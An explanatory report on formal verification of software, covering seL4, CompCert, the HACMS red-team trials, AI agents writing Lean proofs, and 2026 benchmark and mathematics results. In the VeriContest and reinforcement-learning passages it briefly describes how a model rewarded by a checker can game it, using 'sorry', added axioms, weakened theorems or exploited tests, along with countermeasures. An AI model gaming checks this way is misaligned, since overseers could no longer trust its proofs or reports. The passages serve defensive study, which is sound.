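# AI-written proofs and verified code: could they make it cheap enough to replace unverified software?

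## What a machine-checked proof of software is and why most software has none

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property, with a computer checking the proof. The property can be modest (the program never divides by zero) or demanding (a compiler always produces machine code that behaves as the source code does). A precise statement of the property is called a specification. Researchers have built tools for this since the 1960s, and a few groups have used them to produce an operating-system kernel, a C compiler and some cryptographic software with proofs. Almost everyone else ships software without proofs. Spiwack (2026) writes in *Are we formal proofs yet?* that formal proof has been "at best an afterthought" of programming for half a century.

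Language models have begun to write such proofs. In *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), a compiler researcher describes how a coding agent wrote 7,800 lines of proof in about four days. A comparable job had taken the researcher several months by hand. Whether this speed will lead anyone to prove the world's critical software correct, or to rebuild it with proofs, depends partly on what a proof of software is and what it leaves out.

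### Testing some inputs, proving all of them

A test runs a program on one input and compares the result with the right answer. A pass shows only that the program is right on that input, and there are usually too many inputs to test them all. A function that takes four ordinary 32-bit numbers has 128 bits of input. RISC-V International, the body behind an open processor design, calculates that trying every combination of just 100 bits, at one per nanosecond, would take over 40 trillion years. Fuzzing, which feeds a program very many semi-random inputs, catches bugs that hand-written tests miss, but it also reaches only a tiny share of the possible inputs.

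A proof covers all inputs at once because it is derived from the text of the program, without running it. The usual exercise is to prove the correctness of binary search, which looks for a number (the key) in a sorted list by examining the middle element, discarding the half that cannot contain the key, and repeating.

```
search(a, key)
  requires   a is in ascending order
  ensures    result >= 0  implies  a[result] = key
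             result = -1  implies  key is nowhere in a

  low := 0;  high := length(a) - 1
  while low <= high
    invariant  0 <= low  and  high < length(a)
               everything left of low is smaller than key
               everything right of high is larger than key
    mid := (low + high) / 2, rounded down
    if a[mid] < key       then low := mid + 1
    else if a[mid] > key  then high := mid - 1
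    else return mid
  return -1
```

The `requires` line is the precondition, which the caller must guarantee. The `ensures` lines are the postcondition, which the function guarantees in return. The invariant is a statement that stays true throughout the loop. The prover looks for one because a loop can run any number of times, so nobody can check its passes one by one. A tutorial from LEAP at Chapman gives three requirements: the precondition must imply the invariant at the start, each pass must preserve the invariant, and the invariant must imply the postcondition once the loop has ended.

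The invariant holds at the start because nothing lies left of the first position or right of the last. Suppose it holds and the middle element is smaller than the key. The list is sorted, so everything before the middle is also smaller than the key, and moving `low` just past the middle keeps the invariant true. The opposite case works the same way. If the loop ends without finding the key, `low` has passed `high`, so every position is either left of `low` or right of `high`. Every element is therefore too small or too large, and the key is not in the list. The loop must end because the range between `low` and `high` shrinks on each pass.

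The program has a bug on real computers, even though that proof seems to cover lists of any length. Jon Bentley proved a version of the program correct in the textbook *Programming Pearls* (1986) and also tested it. Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, reported that the bug went undetected there for two decades, and that Bloch's own version in Java's standard library had contained it for about nine years. The fault is in `low + high`, because a standard Java integer has 32 bits and a maximum value of 2,147,483,647. In a list of 1.5 billion elements, if the key lies in the upper half, the second pass adds 750 million to 1.5 billion. The sum exceeds the maximum and wraps round to a negative number, so the program tries to read an element at a position near minus one billion. Java stops with an error, while in C the consequences are unpredictable. Tests in the 1980s could not trigger the bug because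 it requires a list of about a billion elements or more, and nobody had lists that long.

The argument above is logically sound, but it treats integers as unlimited in size, which the machine's integers are not. A proof about real software needs an accurate machine model, which is a mathematical description of how a processor and its operating environment execute instructions. Modelling the integers as 32-bit exposes the bug. SBV, a tool that passes such questions to an automatic solver, includes this calculation among its examples and reports an overflow at the addition. The programmer can then compute the middle as `low + (high - low) / 2`, or add a precondition that the list has at most a billion elements. The precondition also makes the proof valid, but the theorem then doesn't cover longer lists. Bloch had to correct the first fix suggested for C, because the C standard leaves the result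 of an overflowing signed addition undefined.

### Who checks the proof

Readers of an argument in prose can nod along past a gap. A proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle, is a program in which people write proofs and which mechanically checks them. The user states a theorem and the assistant displays what remains to be shown. The user gives a command, say to argue by induction on the length of the list, and the assistant displays the smaller goals that are left, until there are none. Underneath, these commands produce a derivation in elementary logical steps, and one small component, the kernel, decides whether the steps are valid. (It has nothing to do with the kernel of an operating system.)

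Because the kernel is small, a user does not have to trust the author of a proof. The commands may contain bugs, and the author may be confused or a language model working by trial and error. None of this matters if the kernel is right, because it rejects any step that does not follow. De Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, calls for a kernel of a few thousand lines, which people can audit completely, with independent reimplementations as a cross-check. De Moura founded Lean, whose kernel has such reimplementations, and *Lean4Lean* (2024) presents one written in Lean itself. Ordinary AI-written code has no kernel to filter out its mistakes, but Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that a hallucinated proof does little harm, since the checker rejects it and the agent has to try again.

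A machine-checked proof still can't be trusted automatically. Lean's reference manual distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means, and it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberately misleading ones. For high-risk cases, it recommends that someone write the theorem statement in a trusted setting and that a separate tool then check that the submitted proof proves exactly that statement. Kernels can also have bugs. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed one that let a malicious program prove any statement, even a false one.

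Automated verifiers divide the work differently. The programmer writes preconditions, postconditions and invariants into the code, much as in the search function above. The verifier turns them into logical conditions and passes these to a solver, a program that searches for a proof automatically. Dafny is a programming language with a verifier built in, Verus checks programs in Rust, and SPARK checks a subset of Ada. A post on the Dafny project's site describes a function that finds the whole-number square root of N by counting r upwards from zero. Its postcondition is r² ≤ N < (r+1)². Dafny can prove this only after the programmer adds one line, the invariant r² ≤ N. The post also reports that when such hints were removed from 326 test programs, the solver still verified all but 83.

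With this automation, the user normally has to trust the solver, which is a far bigger program than a kernel. When a proof fails, it is hard to tell whether the code is wrong, the specification is wrong, or the solver only needs another hint. De Moura, who has a competing tool to promote, adds that such proofs often break when the solver changes version. Large projects also still take a lot of work. The case studies in *Verus*, which include a crash-safe storage system and a memory allocator, came to 6,100 lines of implementation and 31,000 lines of proof.

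### What "verified" covers

A proof's trusted base is everything that must be right for the proof to mean what it appears to mean: the specification, the machine model, the checker and the hardware. *What the Proofs Assume* is the clearest public inventory of one, and covers seL4, a small operating-system kernel known for its proof. The assumptions are that about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code (on ARM processors) and about 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct, that the hardware works as described, and that attached devices do not bypass the processor to overwrite memory. seL4 also has a proof that secrets do not leak from one program to another, but it leaves out timing, so it does not rule out an attacker learning something by measuring how long an operation takes.

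Reviewers can use the list to find the few small pieces they need to inspect, whereas they would have to inspect all of an unverified system. For this reason, the seL4 developers do not regard the list as an embarrassment. The list can also be shortened. On some processors, seL4's proofs cover the compiled program, or binary, so nobody needs to trust the compiler. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, gives the same reason for proving properties of machine code directly.

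The word "verified" therefore conveys very little on its own. Andronick, in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, calls the term overloaded and compares claims by how strong the property is and how far the model is from the real machine. Properties range from "no division by 0" to full functional correctness, which means the program does everything its specification requires. A claim is informative when it specifies which properties were verified, for which artefact, and under which assumptions.

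Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that the company's model Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the exact scope. The proofs cover compiled programs built around 239 entry points, the places where fuzzing tools feed data into a library. The property proved is that the program exits normally, with no crash, no failed internal check and no breach of memory safety, meaning that it never reads or writes memory it should not. The proofs assume an input under 64 MB and a mathematical model of Linux on a RISC-V processor. This guarantee is valuable for software that handles files from strangers. It does not ensure correct output, so an image library could satisfy it while decoding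 every photograph as a black square.

A checker can't determine whether the property was worth proving. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, use the example of a queue that several parts of a program share. Before proving anything about it, someone has to decide whether the theorem should be about memory safety or about items leaving in the order they arrived, whether a request for memory can fail, and which operations happen in a single indivisible step. Auditors do find valid proofs of the wrong property.

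### Two routes to verified software

Anthropic's libraries are an example of in-place verification, which means proving properties of existing software and changing it only to fix bugs the proof attempt uncovers. The alternative is a verified replacement, new or ported software that comes with a proof and is used in place of an unverified program. De Moura describes one such experiment by Kim Morrison, an engineer at the organisation that develops Lean. An AI agent rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original.

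De Moura expects engineers to verify existing code first and later rebuild cryptography, storage, compilers and other software from the ground up. The two approaches may also compete. Existing code usually wasn't written with proof in mind, so engineers who verify it tend to aim for limited properties, such as the absence of crashes, but users hardly have to do anything. The author of a replacement can choose a design that suits the proof and aim for a stronger theorem, but then has to match the old program's speed and behaviour, including its quirks, and persuade people to switch.

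### Why proofs are rare, and what would have to change

Kleppmann argues that proofs are scarce for economic reasons. Proving seL4's 8,700 lines of C correct took 20 person-years, and Kleppmann's self-described wild guess is that a few hundred people in the world can do such work. For most systems, the expected cost of the bugs is lower than the cost of the proofs that would remove them, and users bear much of the cost of bugs while the developer would have to pay for the proof. Kleppmann notes that formal methods remain uncommon even among engineers who build medical devices and aircraft.

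AI bears most directly on that calculation. But a fall in the price of proofs would not be enough to replace unverified software, which seems to require three things:

1. Proofs must become cheap, both to write and to keep up to date as the code changes.
2. Someone must be able to say what should be proved.
3. Users must adopt the result.

Kleppmann expects that once AI writes the proofs, the hard part will be defining the specification, and that progress will soon be limited more by the need for a change of culture than by technology. He also thinks writing a specification is vastly easier than writing a proof by hand. That is plausible for a compression library. For such cases, de Moura points to a useful shortcut, which is to use a slow but obviously correct program as the specification for a fast one. It is harder to see what obviously correct program could serve as the specification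 for a web browser.

Adoption gets less attention than the other two conditions, but *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends that projects to verify small, widely used codebases (under 200,000 lines) include concrete plans for getting the verified code into use. The condition is hardest for replacements to meet because of lock-in, where an old program can stay in use if switching costs too much, even when a better one is free.

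## What verified systems cost before AI and how they held up

Experts wrote the first large software proofs by hand, over years. Two of the programs they verified, the seL4 kernel and the CompCert C compiler, have since been tested and used for more than a decade, and seL4 has flown on a drone while professional hackers attacked it from inside. This history gives a baseline cost for verified software and some evidence of how it behaves outside the laboratory.

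### seL4

An operating-system kernel has full control of the machine, so one fault in it can crash or expose everything that runs on top. seL4 is a microkernel, which gives that control to as little code as possible and leaves file systems, networking and device drivers to ordinary programs. Its first proof was 200,000 lines long for 8,500 lines of C, or more than 23 lines of proof per line of program, according to Heiser (2026) in *seL4*. The proofs have since grown to well over a million lines.

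Estimates of the labour behind the seL4 kernel depend on what they include. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) gives two person-years for designing and writing the kernel, 11 for proving it correct and nine for improving the proof tools. Kleppmann's figure of 20 person-years combines the proof and the tools. Heiser, from the university group that built seL4, excludes the tools because other projects can reuse them. Heiser also says that conventional high-assurance engineering costs just as much and guarantees nothing, but still thinks that only very widely reusable software justifies the expense.

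Heiser cites evidence that the effort needed to verify a system grows with the square of its specification's length, so a specification ten times as long would take about a hundred times the work. Splitting a specification of length n into k independent modules would in theory cut the work from n² to k(n/k)², which is n²/k. With ten modules, the hundredfold increase becomes tenfold. Heiser calls this highly optimistic, and a minimal kernel has little internal modularity. Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code.

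The team finished proving the core theorem, functional correctness, in 2009. They went on to prove that the specification enforces security properties, including integrity (a program cannot change data without authorisation) and confidentiality (information cannot leak between programs).

According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, seL4 gained a confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors in 2026. It also gained a correctness proof, on RISC-V processors, for the version that gives critical and less critical tasks guaranteed shares of processor time. The proofs still cover only a single processor core, and the work on timing leaks is unfinished. Sison reports that a new approach to timing leaks has removed the main reason this work kept breaking the existing proofs.

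Older results can also lapse. In 2011, seL4 gained a sound analysis of the longest time any kernel operation can take. Sillitoe (2026) explains in *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis* that the analysis became unusable around 2017 because nobody maintained the tool behind it and sound data on instruction timings was missing.

The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports no functional-correctness defect in the verified code since 2009. This is the developers' own account, but they also report finding small defects over the same period in every class of unverified code, including the start-up code and the assumptions about hardware and compilers. Some were serious, and the foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) describes one that could crash the kernel, though only in unverified configurations that run virtual machines on x86 processors.

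A bug fixed in July 2026 did affect verified configurations. Processors keep copies of recently used memory in a cache, and seL4's proofs assume that the cache maintenance operations work. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) explains that on 32-bit Arm processors, a program with enough privileges could request this maintenance for memory that was no longer mapped, causing a kernel fault that crashed the whole system. All previous versions had the bug. So the verified code may well have had no defects in over 15 years, but a kernel crash could still have brought down a verified configuration. For the next release, the developers audited the code that the proofs don't cover, and Anthropic reported a number of the problems they fixed.

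### CompCert

A compiler translates source code into machine code, and a bug in it can silently introduce errors into a correct program. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* describes a compiler for a large subset of C, with a proof that it does not introduce such errors. Leroy proves that if a source program never performs an undefined operation, such as reading outside an array, the compiled code terminates or runs forever as the source program would, with the same sequence of inputs and outputs.

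The theorem does not guarantee that the compiler will produce code. Leroy points out that a compiler that rejected every program would count as verified, although it would be useless.

CompCert took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq. The compiler makes up 14% of those lines, the definitions of the languages involved 10%, and the proof 76%, or a little over five lines of proof per line of compiler. The whole project took about half a person-year per thousand lines of compiler, against roughly two and a half per thousand lines of kernel for seL4. Fisher and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gap. The correct behaviour of a compiler can be described briefly, unlike that of a kernel. A compiler also works in separate passes, each with its own proof, while the parts of a microkernel depend on one another.

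Leroy also avoided some proofs. One pass of the compiler has to assign a program's variables to the processor's few registers so that no two values needed at the same time share one. The best-known methods for this are hard to prove correct, so Leroy left the method unverified and proved correct a small checker that inspects each answer and stops the compilation if the answer is wrong. AI-written proofs are usable for the same reason, because a trusted checker can inspect what an untrusted AI produces.

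The best independent test of CompCert came from Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. Its developers compiled each program with several compilers and compared the outputs. By 2011 they had reported 325 bugs and had found some in every compiler they tested, including CompCert. For example, CompCert mishandled `-1 <= (1 && x)`. The right-hand side can only be 0 or 1, so the comparison is always true, but the compiled program evaluated it as false. This bug was in the front end, which had no proof at the time. Others came from the model of the processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. In six years of processor time, Csmith found no wrong code produced by the verified middle of CompCert, a stage where every other compiler tested had bugs.

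Regehr, one of Csmith's developers, later ran two million more random programs through newer versions of CompCert and found no miscompilation. With their optimisers switched off, the standard free compilers did almost as well, with one error from GCC and none from Clang, but CompCert produces faster code than they do in that mode. Regehr expected GCC and Clang to miscompile a few programs in a million with their optimisers on. In a reply, Leroy credited Csmith with finding cases where CompCert stopped with an internal error, which the theorem allows.

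### HACMS

Both systems gave DARPA, the US military's research agency, reason to believe that a larger experiment could work. Its HACMS programme (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems) rebuilt software for several vehicles, including a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter big enough to carry two pilots. A red team of professional penetration testers attacked the vehicles before the work began and again after each of three phases. According to Fisher and colleagues at DARPA and Tufts University, the attackers had the source code, all design documents and usually six weeks, but no physical access. Everyone assumed that the hardware was correct.

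At the start, the red team took over the quadcopter in flight and crashed its operator's computer. The builders then rewrote much of the software in Ivory, a language designed to produce only memory-safe C code. They also proved that the quadcopter ignores any malformed or unauthenticated message. After this phase, the red team couldn't break in.

That result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the proofs. The original quadcopter had no security, and the rebuilt one gained authentication as well as proofs. Fisher and colleagues don't describe a third quadcopter, rebuilt with equal care by ordinary methods, for comparison.

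The next test is stronger evidence. The builders put seL4 on the quadcopter's mission computer, with the critical software in one partition and an unverified Linux system running a camera application in another. They gave the red team full administrator rights inside the Linux partition, which attackers would normally have to break in to get. In flight, the attackers destroyed the camera application but could not leave the partition or disturb the flight controls. Little Bird had a similar setup, and its safety pilot noticed no difference in handling.

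The red team's final report, Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), credits the builders with "an unprecedented level of security" against many important kinds of attack, but it also lists remaining flaws. An aircraft could leave the area its software was supposed to confine it to, because the specification did not match what people meant by confinement. The testers could make a ground vehicle hit obstacles because its designers had modelled its braking badly. Communications also had weaknesses, which is unsurprising since the programme had put much of communications security out of scope. Draper also warned that non-experts misunderstood what the tools guaranteed and so believed they had protection they lacked.

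### Bugs in verified distributed systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for such weaknesses in three research prototypes: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of data on several servers, and the copies must stay consistent even when messages arrive late or out of order. Ordinary developers often get the protocols for this wrong.

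The researchers found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the proved program to the network and the disk. Three were in the verification tools and two in specifications. Verdi's server, for example, assumed that one call to the operating system would return a client's whole request, and it crashed when the network delivered only part of one. Chapar accepted duplicate network packets, so an old update could overwrite a newer one. The worst were two bugs in IronFleet's tools that could make the verifier accept incorrect programs.

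In more than eight months of searching, Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs in the three verified systems, whereas many of the known bugs they examined in mature unverified systems were at the protocol level. They caution that three systems and 16 bugs are a small sample, and that they may have missed some bugs. The faulty components were only a few hundred lines each, and a test kit aimed at them detected 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

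In *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a mailing-list reply to the study, Jones (2017) objected to comparing verified systems with unverified systems in general. Jones argued that the fair test is which technique produces the most reliable software for the same resources. That is a good objection, and the HACMS trials don't answer it either. A team that spent 20 person-years testing and reviewing 8,500 lines of C would presumably also produce an unusually good kernel.

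### How far the record generalises

These cases suggest that proved code rarely fails in the way its theorem excludes, and that the remaining errors are mostly in specifications, assumptions and connecting code. The evidence comes from only a few systems, and Fisher and colleagues' survey of published projects shows how small they were.

| System | Lines of code and proof | Person-years | Speed |
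|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 kernel | 10,000 code, 480,000 proof | 13 | 227 processor cycles per message, against 206 for an unverified microkernel |
| CompCert compiler | 42,000 combined | 3 | 12% slower code than GCC at its second optimisation level |
| FSCQ file system | 24,000 combined | under 5 | 80% of the speed of a simple unverified one |
| certiKOS hypervisor | 2,000 code, 18,500 proof | 1 | under twofold slowdown on most tests |
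| Quark web browser | 5,500 combined | 0.5 | 24% overhead on ten websites |

The seL4 row leaves out the nine person-years spent on tools, and its proof count is larger than Heiser's figure for the first proof. Fisher and colleagues class every system here except seL4 and CompCert as a research prototype. They attribute the lower speeds mostly to the extra work of proof, since each shortcut for a common case needs its own proof and researchers stopped when performance was good enough.

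The builders were also specialists who chose components they had a chance of verifying and often designed the code around the proof. Even using the results took expertise. Heiser notes that most successful seL4 deployments involved either the kernel's creators or several graduates of their university. We can't infer much from this about verifying a million lines of ordinary code when the person writing the specification has never written one before, and Draper Laboratory's warning about non-experts is a reason to expect more trouble in that case.

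Fisher and colleagues drew two lessons from the projects: don't verify existing code, and don't verify all code. The second lesson, to prove only the critical parts, follows largely from the cost of proofs, so it should weaken if proofs become cheap. Cheaper proofs would only partly remove the objection to verifying existing code, because someone would still have to work out first, from the source and the documentation, what the code is supposed to do.

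## How AI systems write proofs, and how they score on controlled tests

Much of the labour in those projects was trial and error with a proof assistant, which people find hard to learn. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* quotes the researcher Nick Benton, who had "rarely felt as stupid and frustrated" as in his first weeks with Rocq. A language model can have thousands of attempts rejected at little cost, and it can see from each rejection what it has yet to prove.

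### One program through the loop

In the basic procedure, the model proposes a proof, and the checker either accepts it or returns an error along with the goals that remain unproved. The model then revises and resubmits the proof until the checker accepts it or the budget runs out.

Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, show enough of one run to follow it. They work at Asymptotic, a company that verifies Rust code for customers. One of their programs reverses the digits of a 32-bit integer, so that 123 becomes 321, and returns 0 if the reversed number does not fit in 32 bits. For non-negative inputs, it amounts to this:

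```
reverse(x)
  cur := x;  res := 0
  while cur > 0
    res := res * 10 + last digit of cur     (if too big, return 0)
    cur := cur without its last digit
  return res
```

The specification defines the right answer by recursion, using whole numbers of unlimited size:

```
helper(n, acc)
  if n = 0             the answer is acc
  otherwise            let new := acc * 10 + last digit of n
    if new is too big  the answer is 0
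    otherwise          the answer is helper(n without its last digit, new)
```

The function should return `helper(x, 0)`. Asymptotic's tool, Rust-Prover, translates the program and the specification into Lean, where every arithmetic operation produces either a value or a failure. A small wrapper calls `reverse`, compares the result with the specification, and fails if they differ. The theorem is that the wrapper returns a value for every 32-bit `x`. A mismatch, a crash, or an endless loop would prevent that, so the theorem rules out all three.

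Each theorem first goes through a fixed series of automatic tactics, as Lean's proof commands are called. An agent running Claude Opus 5.5 then works on whatever they leave unproved. Here the hard part is finding the loop invariant. If an agent proposed only that `cur` and `res` never become negative, Lean would accept that each pass through the loop preserves this, but the invariant would not help prove that `res` is the right answer when the loop ends. The accepted proof uses a stronger invariant, that both variables are non-negative and `helper(cur, res)` equals the right answer.

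For the input 123, the pair (`cur`, `res`) runs through (123, 0), (12, 3), (1, 32) and (0, 321), and `helper` gives 321 for all four. In general, the invariant holds at the start by definition. Each pass of the loop does the same thing as one step of the recursion, so the value of `helper` does not change. If the new number is too big, both the program and `helper` give 0. When `cur` reaches 0, `helper(0, res)` is `res`, so `res` is the right answer. Negative inputs need a little extra work. The lowest, −2,147,483,648, is a special case because its positive counterpart does not fit in 32 bits. The program immediately returns 0 for it, which is correct because its reversed digits would not fit either.

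Written out for Lean, this argument took about 150 lines. The agent's third submission passed, about two minutes after it started.

A model that gets credit for whatever the checker accepts may find ways to cheat. In Lean, it could use `sorry` (a placeholder for a missing proof), add axioms (assumptions without proof), or weaken the theorem. Serbanuta and colleagues therefore require the theorem and the translated program to stay unchanged, byte for byte, and allow only Lean's three standard axioms. They also recheck every accepted proof in a clean copy of the project.

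### Training on the checker's verdict

The checker can also help train the model. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts, a scoring rule rates them, and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely. Programmers can use test results as the score, but Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* that this can teach a model to exploit the tests instead of writing correct code. A proof checker is much harder to exploit, as long as the model cannot choose which theorem to prove.

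Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned to write Lean proofs in this way, and in 2024 it solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (2025) used the same method and also split theorems into smaller goals. A general model proposed the goals and a smaller model proved them. The assembled proofs became training examples, and reinforcement learning then rewarded new proofs that Lean accepted.

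When the only training signal is whether Lean accepts a proof, a proof that fails on its last line scores the same as nonsense, and a model learns nothing from hard theorems it never proves. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by grading how the model splits a theorem into smaller statements, or lemmas. A split counts only if Lean accepts a proof that the lemmas together imply the theorem, and a search through random inputs finds no counterexample to any of them. Without that search, a model could propose a false lemma, from which anything follows.

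Valid splits then earn a score for making the problem simpler. Li and colleagues measure the size d of a statement by counting its logical and program operators. For a theorem G and lemmas L₁ to Lₖ, the score is

S = max(1 − D/d(G), 0), where D = T · log(exp(d(L₁)/T) + … + exp(d(Lₖ)/T)).

D is a smoothed version of the largest lemma's size, and T sets the amount of smoothing. The paper's example is a function that finds the one number in a list that has no duplicate. Its theorem has 18 operators, and a good split gives two lemmas, with 7 and 8 operators. With T = 1, D is about 8.3 and the score is about 0.54. A split that leaves any lemma as large as the theorem scores zero.

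Li and colleagues trained a small open model of 8 billion parameters on 281,000 examples of theorems split into lemmas and 151,000 lemma proofs, mostly from larger models, and then applied reinforcement learning. On VERINA, a set of 189 verification problems, reinforcement learning added only 1.1 to 3.2 percentage points at equal numbers of attempts, in a single training run. Splitting the theorems made much more difference. Gemini-3-Flash proved 19.6% of the problems when it wrote whole proofs, and 54.4% when GPT-5.2-Pro first split the theorems for it. The small model did both the splitting and the proving itself and reached 68.8%.

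The strongest results of late 2026 came from general-purpose models that were given no further training for the task. Ganguly and colleagues, most of them at Amazon Web Services, built EasyProver around Anthropic's off-the-shelf Claude Fable 5. Anthropic may have used rewards from a proof checker when it trained the model.

### Many agents and shared lemmas

A long proof can be too much for one agent to keep track of. In EasyProver, an agent can assign a lemma or an alternative strategy to a child agent. The child starts with an empty history and its own copy of the project, and it can create children of its own. It may work on a lemma for dozens of steps and then return only the lemma, so its failed attempts don't clutter the parent's memory. The parent reads results as they arrive and decides which approaches to continue. The hardest proofs used more than 300 agents.

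Within a single step, EasyProver also tries several tactics at once and passes along only the one that works. In one example, the successful tactic was about 30 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write), while the records of all the attempts totaled about 30,000.

Larger projects need a shared record of what to prove. When Anthropic's Claude agents first tried to write a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, they lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), a laboratory at Columbia University, helped to build. It keeps a graph of theorem statements and their dependencies, which agents use to choose what to prove next. It stores statements and proofs in separate files, which speeds up compilation, and describes every statement in plain language so that agents can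 search for reusable lemmas. Other agents usually checked that a statement was true as written before work on it began. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, this caught several false statements early.

Later projects can reuse lemmas proved in earlier ones. People have built Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, over years, and AI-written libraries now add to it. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes a 16-million-line library of algebraic geometry whose theorems both researchers and agents can import. Software projects can also reuse proofs on a smaller scale. Asymptotic's agents could consult proofs that the checker had already accepted, and had an index of similar proofs.

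Agents can write proof-generating tools as well as proofs. A Lean tactic is a program, so an agent that keeps meeting the same kind of goal can write a tactic for it and reuse it. Lean's kernel checks the resulting proofs like any others.

### The 2026 results in mathematics

Claude wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean over 11 days in August 2026. The proof has 13 million lines, about 65 times as many as seL4's first proof, and includes 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 supporting lemmas. People set priorities and wrote the one-line statement of the goal, but they wrote none of the mathematics. The agents were poor at estimating their own speed. One morning they estimated that the rest of a major component would take one to three weeks, and they finished it that evening.

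Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes the formalization of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages and was written by some 100 mathematicians. Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues write in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the project also revealed a problem in one published argument, which they replaced with a different argument.

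Both projects put existing proofs into a form that a machine could check. The third result was new mathematics. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are spread out. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes the proof as a library of about 17 million lines. The organisations behind Lean and Mathlib endorsed it the next day, and Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes their "full confidence" that it is correct.

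The length of a proof is therefore no longer much of an obstacle for AI agents, though it still causes practical trouble. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard describes how the Fermat proof exhausted a personal computer's memory. It compiled on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. (Line counts also flatter these projects a little. About 2.5 million lines of the Fermat proof are generated boilerplate.)

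Buzzard also points out that Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state, while the statement of the classification depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. He has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the hardest ones. This point matters more for software than his previous one, because theorems about programs usually depend on many lines of definitions too.

### Why software proofs are a different task

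The reasoning in a software proof is usually shallow. The argument for `reverse` fits in a paragraph and uses only school arithmetic, while the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem rests on decades of advanced number theory. Software proofs are laborious because they have many cases and the prover has to treat the program so literally.

In an example from Ganguly and colleagues, a 67-line Rust program sorts the numbers at even positions of a list in ascending order and those at odd positions in descending order. The theorem says only that the program always finishes successfully and returns as many numbers as it received, not that the output is sorted. Translated into Lean, the program is 281 lines long and has six loops, and the accepted proof file is 336 lines long. The agent had to prove details that a mathematician would hardly mention. It had to show that every swap preserves the length of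 a list, since otherwise a later access might fall outside it, and that after i positions one temporary list has (i + 1)/2 elements and the other has i/2, both rounded down.

The other difficulty is that every program defines its own functions and data structures, and no library has lemmas about them. For mathematics, by contrast, Mathlib already contains thousands of facts about prime numbers alone. Li and colleagues add that models can learn mathematical reasoning from the many examples in textbooks and online discussions, but that almost nobody has written down in ordinary language how to prove a program correct.

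Older AI provers had trouble moving from mathematics to software proofs. Goedel-Prover-V2, a model trained for mathematics, proved 92.6% of the problems in miniF2F, a standard set of competition mathematics. When Li and colleagues tested that model and three other mathematical provers on VERINA, with 128 attempts per problem, the scores ranged from 15.9% to 24.3%. The gap seems to be smaller for a strong general model with good tools. EasyProver solved 669 of 672 problems from PutnamBench, a set of university competition mathematics, and nearly everything in several collections of software proofs.

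### Scores on tests of verified code

Benchmarks for verified code differ in how much they give the model. Some provide a program and its specification, so the model writes only the proof. Others provide only the specification, so the model writes the program as well. In the hardest version, the model starts from an English description and writes the specification, the program and the proof. *P³* (2026) compares the main benchmarks on this point. Scores on different tasks are not comparable.

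DafnyBench (2024) is the easiest kind of test. The model receives one of more than 750 Dafny programs with its specification intact and has to restore missing hints such as loop invariants. At first, the best model proved 68% of the programs. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the 2025 vericoding study ran newer models on DafnyBench, and that the best of them proved about 89%. Together, the models proved about 96%.

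The vericoding benchmark contains 12,504 specifications, and for each one the model must write both the program and the proof. Off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Part of the difference is probably due to Dafny's solver, which fills in much of the detail that a Lean proof has to contain. The sets of problems were also not identical across the three languages.

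VERINA and CLEVER, both from 2025, were designed to cover specification, program and proof in Lean. VERINA has 189 introductory programming tasks, and CLEVER has 161 adapted from HumanEval, a set of short coding exercises. The first models tested on VERINA's proof task proved at most 4.9% of the tasks in a single attempt. AlgoVeri, from 2026, covers 77 classical algorithms.

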